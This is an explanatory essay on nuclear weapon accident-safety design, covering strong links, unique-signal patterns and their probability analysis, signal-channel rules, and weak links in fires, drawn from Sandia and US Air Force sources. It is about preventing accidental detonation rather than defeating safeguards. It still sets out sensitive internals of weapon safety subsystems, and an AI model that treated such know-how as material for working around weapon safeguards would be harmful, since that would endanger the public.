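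Fires fed by jet fuel or rocket propellant are among the most common accidents, and Weaver warns that even the most exotic alloys may weaken or melt in them. The barrier can also fail before its walls do. Sandia Laboratories pointed out in 1972 that the insulation inside a strong link may start to conduct when it gets very hot, and that crushing can force electrical contacts together. Stronger parts and more space between conductors would help, but a warhead has little room for either.

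Wolfgang describes a transport accident that brings down a power line onto a weapon. The accident has disabled an ordinary safety switch, but two strong links still block the current. Every component needed for detonation still works, so isolation is providing all the protection. Wolfgang then adds a fuel fire. The strong links eventually weaken until nobody can specify how much safety they provide, while the power line may still be live. If isolation were the only protection, the weapon would stay safe only if the fire went out or the power went off before the strong links failed.

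## Incompatibility and the design of a unique signal

A strong link should open only for a signal that an accident will not produce by chance. Engineers cannot keep stray electricity off the wires that operate the link, because those wires run through ordinary aircraft or missile equipment. They therefore choose a signal whose information is hard to reproduce, even if its energy is easy to reproduce.

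### Signals that Sandia rejected

In the early 1970s Sandia's engineers considered reserving one signal for this purpose, an idea Spray and Cooper call the "forbidden format". They would have looked for an electrical waveform or digital code that no device connected with nuclear weapons had ever used, published it, and told designers never to build it into anything.

The engineers designing the unique signal could not find one that no other designer would ever want to use. Even if they had, they would have had to show that no damaged equipment anywhere in the weapon system could produce it. That would have meant analysing and testing all of that equipment under accident conditions, which the HOTPOINT project suggests would have been hopeless.

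In a related idea, the switch would open only if a "start" pulse and a "stop" pulse arrived a specified interval apart, and any other interval could lock it. Stray pulses would rarely match that interval if their timing were random, but their timing depends on the designs of many components and changes whenever somebody modifies the system. If one component happened to produce pulses at the right interval, a single fault in it could open the switch.

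*Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* (Cooper, 2002) uses a roulette-like wheel to explain the weakness of relying on one rare signal. If someone spins a four-sector wheel once, nobody can put a limit on the chance that it stops at a particular sector without knowing how well balanced the wheel is and how big the sectors are. Now suppose the wheel has two sectors, A and B, and the dangerous result is A followed by B. If A comes up with probability p on every spin, the chance of this result is p × (1 − p), which can never exceed one in four. A bias towards A makes A more likely on the first spin but B less likely on the second.

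This limit holds even if the wheel's bias is unknown, as long as one spin does not affect the next. A unique signal extends the idea to many spins.

### A maze with no way back

Spray and Cooper compare a unique signal to a maze with a series of forks. Each fork offers two directions, turning back is impossible, and one wrong turn leads to a dead end.

In a strong link, the discriminator acts as the maze, and steel teeth inside it typically represent the correct turns. Each correct input advances the discriminator one position, while a wrong input locks it in a safe condition. *Design and simulation of a unique signal mechanism* (1982) describes a device whose discriminator must then be reset by hand.

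Modern signals have 24 forks, giving 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible routes, only one of which opens the switch. If stray inputs were as random as coin tosses, half of all attempts would lock the switch at the first fork, and only about one in 1,000 would get past the tenth. Locking disables the weapon until the switch is reset, which is acceptable in an abnormal environment because the weapon need not work there.

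### Events, formats and the pattern

Each choice of direction is an event. Spray and Cooper label the two types A and B rather than 0 and 1, to avoid confusion with computer bits. An event's format is its physical form. A short electrical pulse might stand for A and a long one for B, but two voltages, two flashes of light, or a push and a pull on a stiff cable would also work. The pattern is the order in which the As and Bs must arrive.

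The signal's safety depends only on an accident being very unlikely to produce all the events in the right order. The designers do not try to prevent an accident from producing individual events, since any loose live wire might do that.

Designing the switch to respond only to pulses of a very precise length adds no protection. The tight tolerance would turn some stray pulses into what Spray and Cooper call non-events, which neither advance the discriminator nor lock it. Any number of non-events can arrive between two real events without changing the result, and the next pulse that has an effect will still be an A or a B. A tight tolerance could even reduce protection, because a wrong event locks the switch and a non-event does not.

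Designers can therefore choose any format that suits the equipment, and can translate one format into another along the way if they handle one event at a time. But the format must represent each event the same way throughout the signal. If a long pulse meant A at one position and B at another, a fault that only repeated long pulses could produce a changing pattern of As and Bs.

The pattern for a given device is usually fixed and unclassified. Unlike a password, it does not need to be secret, because a unique signal only has to prevent accidents. Other measures guard against deliberate misuse.

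### Equal numbers of As and Bs

An accident does not necessarily produce As and Bs equally often, because damaged equipment can be unpredictable without being random. Spray and Cooper show how much this matters by using a deliberately bad pattern of 23 As followed by one B.

If event types A and B are equally likely and each event is independent of the others, the chance of producing a particular sequence of 23 As and one B is (1/2)²⁴, or about 6 in 100 million. If A instead occurs 23 times in 24, the chance is (23/24)²³ × 1/24, or about 1.6 per cent, which is more than 260,000 times as high. An ordinary fault, such as a loose wire that kept touching the same contact, could easily produce mostly As.

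If a pattern has *a* As and *b* Bs, and each event is independently an A with probability p, the chance of producing the pattern is pᵃ × (1 − p)ᵇ. This is highest when p equals *a*/(*a* + *b*), the share of As in the pattern. The most dangerous accident for a given pattern is therefore one that produces As and Bs in the same proportions as the pattern.

With 12 of each, the chance is [p × (1 − p)]¹². Since p × (1 − p) is at most 1/4, the chance is at most (1/4)¹², again about 6 in 100 million. A mild bias, with A occurring 60 per cent of the time, lowers the chance to about 4 in 100 million. The bias that was dangerous for the first pattern, with A occurring 23 times in 24, lowers it to about 2 in 10¹⁷.

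Spray and Cooper call this event-wise balance. It applies their general aim that no accident should be more likely to produce the right signal than a purely random one, and that any tendency to repeat should make the right signal less likely.

A balanced pattern has a small drawback, which Cooper calculates. Some electronic systems tend to produce two values in equal numbers. If an accident could produce only sequences with 12 As and 12 Bs, all equally likely, there would be about 2.7 million possibilities instead of 16.8 million, and the chance of producing the right one would rise about sixfold, to about 4 in 10 million. This increase is tiny compared with the danger of an unbalanced pattern.

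### What follows what

Strict alternation between A and B also gives 12 of each, so it passes the balance test. But a live wire swinging between two contacts would produce the same pattern, and once the first event was right, all the others would follow.

The earlier calculation missed this because it assumed that events are independent. To allow for a fault in which each event affects the next, Spray and Cooper use conditional probabilities. P(B|A) means the probability that the next event is a B if the last one was an A. They also count the pairs of neighbouring events in the pattern: AA is the number of times an A follows an A, AB is the number of times a B follows an A, and so on. The probability of producing the pattern is then:

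P(A|A)^AA × P(B|A)^AB × P(A|B)^BA × P(B|B)^BB

The first two factors describe what happens after an A, and the other two describe what happens after a B. Each pair has the form pᵃ × (1 − p)ᵇ, so it is highest when the probabilities match the ratios in the pattern. The worst value of P(A|A) is therefore AA/(AA + AB), the worst value of P(A|B) is BA/(BA + BB), and the other two probabilities are one minus these.

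In strict alternation, neither A nor B ever follows itself, so the 23 pairs are 12 AB and 11 BA. The worst values of P(B|A) and P(A|B) are both 1, so the result is also 1.

A good pattern has nearly equal numbers of all four pairs. Since 23 does not divide evenly by four, the closest possible split is three sixes and a five. With AA = 6, AB = 6, BA = 5 and BB = 6, the highest probability is:

(6/12)⁶ × (6/12)⁶ × (5/11)⁵ × (6/11)⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷

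This is about 12 in 100 million, roughly twice the earlier figure of 6 in 100 million. Almost all the difference is because the formula counts only the 23 pairs and takes the first event as given. The missing BA pair raises the probability by about 5 per cent.

The formula also shows that some designs that look complicated give no protection. Spray and Cooper consider a switch with ten separate input wires that must receive pulses in a fixed order. Only one wire can correctly follow each of the others, so the worst-case probability is 1. They get the same result for a switch that a common type of electric motor opens in 48 steps. The steps cycle through the same four inputs twelve times, so each input always has the same successor. The signal is twice as long as a modern one, but a simple repeating fault could produce all of it.

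### Why there are only two types of event

More types of event would allow a shorter signal. Twelve choices among four types give the same 16.8 million possibilities as 24 choices between two. Cooper uses a smaller example to show why this is a bad trade.

If all events are equally likely and independent, the four-event pattern ABCD and a well-balanced pattern of eight As and Bs each have a 1 in 256 chance of occurring. But each letter in ABCD appears only once, so a fault that makes B always follow A, C follow B and D follow C produces the whole pattern if it starts at A. If the four starting points are equally likely, that happens one time in four. In the eight-event pattern, A and B are each followed sometimes by A and sometimes by B, so the worst fault of this kind produces it only about one time in 216.

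Using two types also simplifies the hardware. Spray and Cooper note that a discriminator with more options at each fork would be more complex, but would allow only a slightly shorter signal for the same safety.

### Regularities that the pair formula misses

A pattern can have the right balance of events and pairs and still be too regular. One example is AABB repeated. The pair formula gives it the same good result, about 1.2 in 10 million, because the formula covers only faults in which an event depends on the one before it. A fault in which each event depends on the previous two could produce the whole pattern with certainty, by switching type after two matching events and repeating the last type after two different ones.

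Designers could also balance groups of three events, and Cooper gives an invented pattern that does this. But Sandia has not made such balance a goal. There are many other kinds of dependence, and extending the balance tends to make a pattern easier to produce by a simple calculation.

Spray and Cooper instead add several rules based on how equipment tends to fail:

- The pattern has no more than four events of the same type in a row, because natural processes tend to continue once they have begun. A limit of three would leave too few patterns that could meet the other rules.
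- Single As, pairs of As and longer groups of As occur in different numbers from the matching groups of Bs. A fault would therefore have to produce As in a different way from Bs.
- Long strings do not recur, whether in the same form, backwards, or with As and Bs swapped. This makes it harder for a fault that has produced part of the pattern by luck to produce more by repeating itself. The practical limit is about six events.
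- The pattern has no underlying cycle and does not read the same from both ends.
- It has as little as possible in common with other unique signals, including the one for the weapon's other safety subsystem.

Computer programs can apply most of these rules. According to Spray and Cooper, the programs reduce the possible patterns first to hundreds and then to tens. People still examine the remaining patterns, because a pattern can pass the numerical tests while being almost periodic. Spray and Cooper give an example with groups of three As and three Bs in which only two events are changed. Cooper adds that experienced staff may reject a pattern "on the basis of discomfort alone".

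Cooper gives an example of what the usual tests can miss. A simple electronic circuit with five storage stages, of a type widely used to generate random-looking numbers, reproduces 23 of the 24 events in one test pattern. The pattern has balanced events and pairs, and it does about as well as patterns in actual use on several standard measures of randomness. It is an imperfect counterexample because it has five Bs in a row, which breaks the limit of four, but it still shows that a sequence can look random and be easy for a common circuit to produce.

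The evidence for these rules is weaker than the evidence for balance. The two balance rules follow from algebra, given the assumptions about how events depend on each other. Spray and Cooper base the others on engineering experience and give no data on how often damaged wiring produces long runs, mirror images or repeated strings. The rules are still easy to follow as a precaution, because designers have millions of patterns to choose from and need only a few.

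### Why 24 events are enough

Sandia wanted each of a weapon's two main safety subsystems to fail in fewer than one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 accidents, so that together they could meet Walske's limit of one in a million. Each subsystem can fail because its hardware breaks or because an accident produces its signal. Spray and Cooper wanted the signal's share of the risk to be insignificant, because the signal is easy to lengthen while hardware is hard to improve beyond a certain point.

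They also allowed for unnoticed weaknesses that might make a 24-event pattern behave like a shorter one. They judged that the pattern could lose two or three orders of magnitude of protection and still be adequate. Starting from 1.2 in 10 million, a hundredfold loss gives about 1 in 80,000, which is well within either target. A thousandfold loss gives about 1 in 8,000, which is comfortably within a target of 1 in 1,000 but slightly above a target of 1 in 10,000.

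With a pattern of 16 events, the probability would start at about 3 in 100,000, and a hundredfold loss would raise it to 3 in 1,000, which misses both targets. Spray and Cooper describe the choice of 24 events as partly engineering judgement, with a margin for hardware problems as well as unrecognised patterns.

### Switches that can try again

All these figures assume that a strong link allows only one try. Some delivery systems needed a way to reverse the process after the crew had committed to it, so designers built a switch that also responds to a third type of event, "Reset". Reset returns the discriminator to its starting position, even if a wrong event has locked it.

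A faulty circuit could send a resettable switch one wrong pattern after another until it happened on the right one. Opening the switch could then change the circuit in a way that cut off further inputs, and the switch would stay open because no wrong pattern would arrive to make it safe again. Spray and Cooper conclude that a resettable switch can only delay an accidental opening, whereas a switch that allows a single try can prevent it.

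The chance of an accidental opening is roughly the chance per try multiplied by the number of tries. The number of tries depends on how long the fault lasts and how quickly the switch can accept a complete pattern. Sandia's engineers assumed that an electrical fault was already present when the crew loaded the weapon and went uncorrected for 30 days, operating the switch as fast as possible the whole time. They deliberately made the assumption severe so that crews would not need special operating restrictions.

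Suppose a fault lasts 30 days and each try takes 10 seconds, allowing 259,200 tries. With a balanced 24-event pattern, the chance of an accidental opening would be about 3 per cent. Reducing this to one in 10,000 would require a chance per try below about 4 in 10 billion. That would take around 33 balanced events, before any allowance for hidden weaknesses.

Sandia's first strong link was resettable and used a pattern of 47 events. Modern designs use 24 events and have no electrical reset. The extra length of the first pattern gave less protection than it might appear to. Cooper calculates that when each event can depend on the one before, the worst-case probability of producing the pattern is about 8 in a billion per try, which is about a million times the probability for 47 fair coin tosses. A well-balanced pattern of 28 events would give about the same protection under this measure.

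### Why the small numbers are not guarantees

By 2002 Sandia had about 25 years of mathematical work on unique signals. In a reassessment that year, Cooper supported the basic method but argued against claiming that the risk of an accidental signal is as low as (1/2)²⁴. Events in an accident may depend on each other in more ways than the pair formula covers. Bypasses add further risk, so even a perfect pattern would not make the whole subsystem that safe.

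Cooper illustrates the problem of unknown probabilities with two coins that are bent in unknown ways. An analyst might assume that the coins are independent and that, for each one, every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The average chance of getting two heads is then exactly one in four, and the true chance appears very unlikely to be close to 1. But nobody has shown that either assumption is correct. If both coins were bent so that they always landed heads, the true chance would be 1. Repeating the calculation for 24 events gives a very small number that looks precise only because of the assumptions.

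Sandia National Laboratories' *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* had already described such estimates as deceptive in 1988, because the risk depends on what other traffic the communication channel carries. Cooper deals with this by giving a range, which for a modern pattern runs from 1.2 in 10 million to about 2.5 in 100,000. The higher figure comes from a rule of thumb that allows for several forms of dependence by removing a third of the orders of magnitude in the original estimate. Even at that figure, the signal is about 40 times less likely to fail than a target of one in 1,000 allows.

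Cooper also found that apparently small design changes could remove much of the protection. In one strong link design from around 1990, never used, the same type of event alternated between a rise and a fall in voltage, so the form of each event depended on earlier ones. This dependence raised the worst-case probability from 1.2 in 10 million to 5.1 in 10 million, and the gap widened with longer chains of dependence.

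Some proposed switches would have lost more protection because their drive mechanisms could move through several positions during one long pulse, allowing one input to take the place of several events. A fault could operate such a switch with only about half as many inputs, though their lengths would also matter. Cooper calculated a worst-case probability of about 2 in 100,000 for these switches, almost 200 times the figure for a switch that advances one position at a time.

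Designers outside Sandia sometimes calculated very low probabilities of an accidental match by assuming that everything was random. In one system, eight keystrokes generated the full signal, and its designers put the chance at about 2 in 10 billion. Cooper got about 4 in 1,000 with slightly different assumptions about which keys might follow each other. Neither figure is reliable, and an estimate that can change by a factor of more than ten million is of little use as a safety guarantee.

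Another proposal added 429 software checks before the signal could reach the strong link. Every check reported its result through the same bit in the computer, so if that bit stuck in the "passed" position, all 429 checks would pass. If the checks had been independent, and an accident had a one-in-two chance of passing each, it would have passed all of them with a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁹.

### Testing the patterns in use

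In *Unique Signal Mathematical Analysis Task Group FY03 Status Report*, Cooper, Johnston and colleagues (2003) compared the seven 24-event patterns in use with Sandia's own design goals and found that none met every goal. Most of the failures they listed were long strings that recurred backwards or with As and Bs swapped. One pattern also did not have the best possible balance of pairs.

A computer search of the possible 24-event patterns found 356 that met the main numerical restrictions. The need for patterns to work alongside each other narrowed the choice further. The group compared 12 patterns, including five new candidates, and only 9 of the 66 possible pairs met all the desired limits on what two patterns may share.

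These failures don't make the patterns unsafe. The goals on repeated strings are precautions against faults that engineers can imagine but have not measured, and missing one by a few events has no known effect on the risk. Cooper and colleagues found no significant safety problem with the patterns in use, but concluded that the patterns were less resistant to dependent processes than earlier analysts had thought.

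No pattern can resist every possible process. Cooper had shown in 2002 that adding three regular oscillations and sampling the result 24 times could reproduce a pattern in actual use. Allan White, a NASA mathematician in the 2003 group, used models in which each event depends on the current state of a system. A sufficiently elaborate model of this kind can produce any chosen signal with certainty. The method therefore assumes that accidents are unlikely to create such an elaborate generator. This assumption is reasonable for crossed wires and swinging contacts, but harder to defend for a damaged computer, which may already contain complicated circuits and programs.

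Anna Johnston, the Sandia mathematician who ran the search, noted that she did not fully understand the reasons behind the design goals. She concluded that either better patterns exist or the goals could be improved.

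## Strong links and the signal's path from operator to weapon

A well-chosen pattern protects a weapon only if nothing between the operator and the strong link makes that pattern easier to produce. The signal travels from a source, such as a console in an aircraft, through a communication channel to the discriminator in the strong link. The channel may contain anything from copper wire to computers. Sandia's engineers analyse and test the source and the strong link closely, but they designed the signal so that they would not have to do the same for the channel.

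### Inside a strong link

Plummer and Greenwood divide a strong link into four parts. A driver turns electrical pulses into motion, and the discriminator checks the order of the motions. An energy control element opens or closes the path into the exclusion region, and a status monitor shows its position.

The drivers are solenoids or motors that run on simple direct or alternating current, like the motor in an old ready/safe switch. That motor moved the switch contacts directly, whereas a strong link has a discriminator between the drivers and the energy control element. Stray power may cause a movement, but the energy path stays blocked until all the movements have occurred in the right order.

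A made-up strong link with a pattern of only four events, A-B-B-A, shows how this works:

| Input | What the discriminator needs next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Advances one position |
| A pulse too weak to move a driver | B | Nothing changes |
| B | B | Advances one position |
| A | B | Locks |

The weak pulse does not count as an event. After the last input, even a correct A-B-B-A sequence would have no effect. No other part of the safety subsystem checks whether an event is correct.

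The energy control element can be a set of electrical contacts, but a high enough voltage can jump the gap between open contacts. Some later strong links therefore use magnetic parts, which pass energy only when the discriminator has moved them into place. Others move a small explosive pellet or an optical part. In Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks*, engineering manager Marcus Craig compares the firing system of the W76-1, a submarine missile warhead with two strong links, to a vault whose doors open only for their unique signals. The warhead's electrical strong link has 250 pieces and is assembled by hand.

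### A channel that never holds the pattern

Spray and Cooper set three rules for the channel:

- It carries each event individually.
- It stores no knowledge of the correct pattern.
- It treats every event in the same way.

If the channel carries one event at a time, a single fault can produce only one event, and no component can change the order because none ever has two events to rearrange. A burned or crushed channel is then another source of stray As and Bs, which the pattern and the discriminator already have to withstand. The probability calculations for unique signals assume that events arrive this way and are invalid if one action can produce several events.

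A stored copy of the pattern is dangerous in two ways. An accident might release the copy and send it to the strong link. A damaged component might also use the copy as a filter, comparing each stray event with the pattern and passing on only the correct ones. The strong link would then never receive the wrong event that should lock it. Without the filter, random As and Bs would have one chance in 16.8 million of opening a 24-event switch. With it, they would open the switch after about 48 inputs on average, because each input would be right half the time.

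Even partial knowledge of the pattern counts. To find it, Spray and Cooper suggest asking what would have to change if the weapon used a different pattern. Any part of the channel that would need changing contains some knowledge of the current pattern.

Treating all events alike means that no component may count them and no event may carry a number showing its place in the sequence. If events were numbered, a device that stored them might send them on in numerical order instead of the order in which they arrived. Events that arrived in a harmless order could then leave in the correct order.

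The US Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2020) calls the older approach energy control. Its safety depends on keeping operating power away from the weapon, so designers must isolate each critical circuit, physically and electrically, from every other circuit. The circuits for monitoring and controlling the weapon may not share a connector with non-nuclear functions. By contrast, ordinary equipment can carry the events of a unique signal, which the manual classes as information control.

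The channel is exempt only from proof that it will behave safely in an accident. In normal environments, the US Air Force still requires the chance of accidentally sending the signal to be below one in a million per delivery vehicle over the system's lifetime. Engineers must also make sure that the channel follows the three rules, which is easy for a wire but harder for a computer with a large memory.

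### Digital channels and error correction

A single wire satisfies the rules almost automatically, because pulses travel along it one at a time and arrive in the order they were sent. But a digital system can handle many events at once. All 24 events fit into three bytes, so a programmer seeking efficiency would naturally put them in one message.

One mistake could then deliver the whole pattern, so an accident would no longer have to produce all 24 elements correctly in a row. For example, a computer might fetch the wrong item from memory, or a device on a shared data line might accept a message meant for another device.

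Spray and Cooper therefore allow only one event in the largest unit of data that the equipment processes as a whole. If a computer works with 32-bit words, each event gets a whole word, although one bit would be enough to distinguish A from B. If components exchange messages, each event gets its own message, and if the channel encrypts data in blocks, each event gets its own block. Encryption may be necessary for security, but it adds no protection against accidents. Sending events separately puts little load on a modern data line, which can easily carry 24 short messages and will rarely have to send them.

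In 1988 Sandia National Laboratories suggested sending each event separately at the highest level of the communication protocol, to reduce the ways events could depend on each other. Cooper notes that separate communication was Sandia policy by 2002.

Digital systems often send a message twice in case the first copy is lost, so the receiver must distinguish a repeated event from a new one. The sender can attach a single bit that flips with each new event. If the bit has not changed since the last message, the receiver treats the message as a repeat. Numbering the events would break the rule against position information.

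Error correction is allowed as long as it works on one event at a time. Suppose seven 0s stand for A and seven 1s stand for B, and the receiver reads each seven-bit word as whichever is closer. Up to three bits can flip without changing the result. Correction makes it easier for a fault to produce an A or a B, since every seven-bit word now counts as one or the other. This does not weaken the signal, because its safety does not depend on individual events being hard to produce. Spray and Cooper describe an accident that connects a voice circuit to a strong link. If the strong link responds only to how long the microphone is switched on, "Yes!" and "No!" could both register as the same short pulse.

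An odd number of bits helps here. With eight bits, four could match A and four could match B, and the designers would need an extra rule to break the tie. Each extra rule is another place where knowledge of the pattern could enter.

Correcting errors across the whole pattern would be a serious mistake. A system that repaired up to two wrong events out of 24 would produce the correct sequence from 301 inputs: the correct sequence itself, 24 with one error and 276 with two. Repairing up to three errors would raise the total to 2,325. Software written specially for unique signals could be even worse. Spray and Cooper warn against a lookup table that replaces the first unrecognisable input with the correct first event, the second with the correct second event, and so on. Such a table would contain the pattern, even if its designers intended it only to improve reliability.

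### Keeping the pattern away from the console

At the operator's end, Spray and Cooper start from the premise that once someone enters the unique signal, the safety subsystem that relies on it immediately stops protecting against accidents. Designers cannot trust ordinary equipment in the channel to stop the signal. Spray and Cooper also reject circuits that would detect an accidental entry and block it, because the same accident could damage those circuits.

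Their solution is to keep the pattern in a separate component, such as a plug-in memory key, a smart card or a printed bar code, which the operator inserts into a reader only when the weapon is to be used. An empty reader cannot produce the pattern, so engineers can treat it as the start of the channel. The reader must follow the same rules as the rest of the channel. For example, a bar-code reader may send each bar as it scans it, but it may not scan the whole code into memory first.

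The separation must be large and obvious, and the component must hold all the information in the pattern. If the console already stored 20 of the 24 events, a random fault would have to supply only the other four, and the chance of it producing the correct four would be 1 in 16.

Physical distance isolates information by keeping the pattern away from the reader at the console, just as a barrier in the weapon keeps energy away from the firing set. The channel between the console and the weapon has no such barrier and relies on incompatibility.

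The US Air Force has a similar rule for the unique signal generator, the device that produces the sequence of events. The information the generator needs must be physically unavailable to it until use, and the system must erase that information after sending the signal.

Tests and training could undo this separation. If a crew practised with the real signal, faulty insulation might let it reach a live weapon, or a computer might still have it stored when a live weapon was connected later. Spray and Cooper recommend a separate test signal that uses the same kinds of event in a deliberately regular pattern. This test signal breaks nearly all the rules for a good unique signal, so it shares little with any real one. A second test with the As and Bs swapped checks that the channel can carry both types of event at every position.

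### Eight keystrokes for 47 events

Aircraft and other control consoles often have keyboards already, and some designers used them as the source of the signal. Sandia's first strong link needed a signal of 47 events. These fell into eight groups, each containing only A events or only B events, so the designers let the operator type eight digits, one for the length of each group. Equipment further along the channel expanded the digits into the full signal.

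The digits were hexadecimal, which means that each had 16 possible values. The number of possible inputs therefore fell sharply:

- 47 events with two choices each give 2⁴⁷, or 140,737,488,355,328 sequences.
- Eight digits with 16 choices each give 16⁸, or 4,294,967,296 entries.

The second number is smaller by a factor of 32,768. The actual loss is greater, because only about 2 per cent of the entries, or about 81 million, add up to exactly 47 events. The keyboard could therefore produce at most one in every 1.7 million of the possible sequences.

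Almost all the missing sequences were harmless, so losing them made it more likely that an accidental signal would be the correct one. For example, a swinging wire might produce strict alternation, which would lock the strong link, but that pattern has 47 groups and the keyboard system could send only eight. The expansion equipment therefore filtered out most of the wrong patterns an accident might otherwise have sent. Some entries with the wrong total could also leave the strong link partly advanced but not locked.

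If every entry were equally likely, the chance of the right one would be about 2 in 10 billion. Spray and Cooper instead apply the pair formula to the keystrokes and get one in four, because in the correct entry one key is followed by two different keys and every other key has only one successor. This is a worst case, but it means that a simple dependence between keystrokes could remove almost all the protection. Adding more keys would not help, because an accident need not involve the unused ones.

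The expansion equipment was often near the weapon, so the shortened signal travelled through most of the channel. Engineers would then have had to analyse how all the equipment in that part of the channel might behave in an accident, and the unique signal was supposed to make that analysis unnecessary.

A keyboard could follow the rules if it had one key for A and one for B, and the operator pressed a key for every event. But an operator who got 1 per cent of keystrokes wrong would enter all 47 correctly only about 62 per cent of the time. Even a 24-event signal would fail about one time in five. Spray and Cooper conclude that designers should avoid keyboards altogether.

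### Intent and trajectory signals

An operator enters an intent signal directly. A generator further along the path produces a trajectory signal after sensors detect the conditions of a real delivery, though a person must still start that process by launching or releasing the weapon.

Unlike an intent signal, a trajectory signal depends on sensing the weapon's surroundings, so even a perfect pattern would not help if an accidental fall could make the generator send it. At Goldsboro, the falling bombs experienced much of what they would have in a deliberate drop. Designers must therefore make sure that neither the launch or release command nor the sensed conditions can occur by accident.

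The first generation of weapons with strong links used one signal of each type. By the early 1980s, according to Cooper, the goal had become "double intent", in which a person initiates two different and unrelated signals, one for each strong link. The Pershing II missile was the first to use a form of double intent.

Double intent has a drawback, which follows from Spray and Cooper's premise about entering the signal. If the crew sends both signals while the bomb is still on the aircraft, both strong links may open before release. If one link needed a trajectory signal instead, it would normally stay closed until the weapon was in flight. Sensors elsewhere in the weapon can still provide some protection. The US Air Force requires the signal that opens the strong link to begin with human intent, and also requires a separate device that senses the weapon's environment or trajectory.

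One aircraft or ship may carry several types of weapon, so designers must also ensure that no type's intent pattern is the same as another's trajectory pattern. Otherwise, a signal that the crew sends before release could open a strong link that should open only in flight.

### Buffers and check copies

A bomber crew may enter the signal and then have to call off the attack. A strong link that allows only one try has no electrical reset, so some weapons have a buffer, a memory that holds the signal's events until the bomb leaves the aircraft. If the crew cancels, a "resafe" command erases the buffer and fills it with a harmless pattern.

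The buffer keeps the strong link closed for longer, but it stores the whole pattern in one place inside the weapon. A fault that sent the stored pattern to the strong link would not have to generate it. Spray and Cooper accept this arrangement as an exception that needs special safety attention.

Crews also want to check whether the buffer is safe or ready. They could compare its contents with a copy of the correct pattern stored in the system, but an accident might send that copy to the strong link. An accident could also, in effect, allow many tries at a switch designed to allow only one. Suppose a fault loads a new pattern into the buffer every second, and the damaged checking circuit passes the contents on only when they match the copy. The strong link never receives a wrong pattern, so it never locks. If each try has a 1.2 in 10 million chance of success, the chance of a match within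 a day is about 1 per cent.

Some systems avoid storing the pattern itself by using a one-way transform, a calculation that is easy to perform but hard to reverse. The weapon transforms the buffer's contents and sends back the result, and the system compares it with a stored result for the correct pattern. Spray and Cooper consider this "non-ideal". Engineers would have to show that no accident could reverse the calculation, and the comparison could still allow repeated tries.

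The check copy is preferably kept in the same separated component as the pattern. The console permanently stores only the harmless "safe" pattern. When the operator asks for the buffer's status, the weapon sends back the buffer's contents, and the console compares them with the safe pattern. If they match, the display shows "safe". If they do not match and nobody has inserted the component, the console can show only "unknown" or "not safe". With the component inserted, it can also confirm that the buffer is ready.

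The weapon may compress its reply into one message because the reply is output from the buffer, not input to it. When the buffer is ready, the reply still contains the complete pattern, but by then an operator has deliberately entered the signal.

Cooper warned in *Communication techniques for safely transmitting and verifying unique signals* that improper use of unique signals and status checks could create a false sense of complacency. The keyboard and the check copy both fit this warning. Each made the system easier to use or more reliable in normal conditions but left the pattern and the strong link unchanged, so a reviewer who looked only at those unchanged parts would have missed the problem.

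### Protection against accidents only

Spray and Cooper also want physical safeguards at the console. A seal wire shows whether anyone has touched the control, and mechanical features keep an accidental bump from entering the signal. They state that these are safety features, not security features. The safeguards are meant to guard against the "friendly fiddler", in effect a curious or careless person who means no harm, rather than a determined adversary.

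The same limit applies to the signal. Plummer and Greenwood compare a strong link to a combination lock. The comparison describes the mechanism well but can mislead, because the combination is not secret.

The US Air Force requires designers to keep the function that opens the strong link separate and independent from the one that authorises use. Its software manual, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), likewise treats the entry of a permissive action link code and the unique signal as different critical signals.

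The Air Force's safety analysts are not allowed to count a coded lock as accident protection on aircraft. They must assume someone has already unlocked it, and the weapon must still meet its safety limits. They may count the lock on a ground-launched missile only if the missile's users agree to leave it locked until immediately before launch.

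## Inoperability and weak links that fail first

Isolation cannot outlast every fire, so ENDS relies on a weak link to disable the weapon before the isolation fails. Donnell defines a weak link as a part needed for detonation that fails predictably and irreversibly in specific abnormal environments. The firing set's capacitor is a common choice.

Donnell calls the overall goal assured safety, which means that dangerous energy stays isolated from the weapon until the weapon is irreversibly inoperable, after which isolation no longer matters.

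### A part the weapon cannot do without

A weak link must be a part the weapon cannot detonate without, so one of two duplicate fuzes would not qualify. It should also have a function that wreckage cannot perform. Char can conduct current in place of a melted solder joint, but it is very unlikely to store energy and release it in one pulse, as a firing capacitor must.

Unlike an ordinary fuse, a weak link responds to the fire itself, and its failure leaves the weapon unable to work. A fuse blows to protect the equipment behind it, which works again once somebody replaces the fuse. A fuse also responds to the current flowing through it, so it may stay intact in a fire if no current flows.

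A switch that opens is not enough, because it can close again. ACHR News, a trade publication for heating and cooling contractors, describes heaters with temperature limit switches that reset themselves. If a heater keeps overheating, the switch cycles on and off, and its contacts may eventually weld together, leaving it unable to disconnect the heater.

A weak link has to fail irreversibly because the damage to the strong links is also permanent. Suppose a warhead relied instead on a switch that opened at 150 °C and closed again at 120 °C. A fuel fire would open the switch and then ruin the strong links. When the fire went out and the wreck cooled, the switch would close. The weapon could then work again, with nothing to isolate it from a fallen power line that might still be live.

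The term "weak link failure" is awkward because the safety system works when the weak link fails. Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004) call it an oxymoron for this reason in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*.

### The thermal race

In a fire, the weak link must fail before the strong links or the barrier. Engineers call this the thermal race. Wolfgang compares it to whether an ice-cream bar or a steel combination lock will melt first, and to the small part in a fire sprinkler that melts to release the water. That part must melt long before the steel sprinkler head does.

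If the weak link fails before the strong link, as designed, the weapon stays safe throughout the fire. At first both links work, and the strong link keeps stray power out. Then the weak link fails while the strong link still holds, so the weapon has two protections. Wolfgang points out that if the strong link fails later, the failed weak link has to meet the one-in-a-million limit alone.

Donnell illustrates the race with a weak link that fails at 300 °F (about 150 °C) and a strong link that fails at 1,100 °F (about 590 °C). The weak link would fail first if both parts were always equally hot, but a fire may burn against one side of a weapon and heat them unevenly. In this example, the strong link fails first only if, when it reaches its failure temperature, it is more than about 440 °C hotter than the weak link.

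Plummer and Greenwood say that the strong link and weak link should ideally be close together, so that they go through the same conditions. In the first weapons with strong links, the weak link was the capacitor, which was sometimes some distance from the strong link. A local hot spot could then damage the strong link before the capacitor failed. In a later design, the strong link moved a small explosive pellet into position to complete the firing path. The pellet was also the thermal weak link, so the two links were in almost the same place.

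Only a weak link next to the strong link gives similar protection whichever side of the weapon a fire is on. A weak link on the outside of the weapon would heat up sooner in a fire on its own side, but in a fire on the opposite side it would be cooler than the strong link.

### The probability of loss of assured safety

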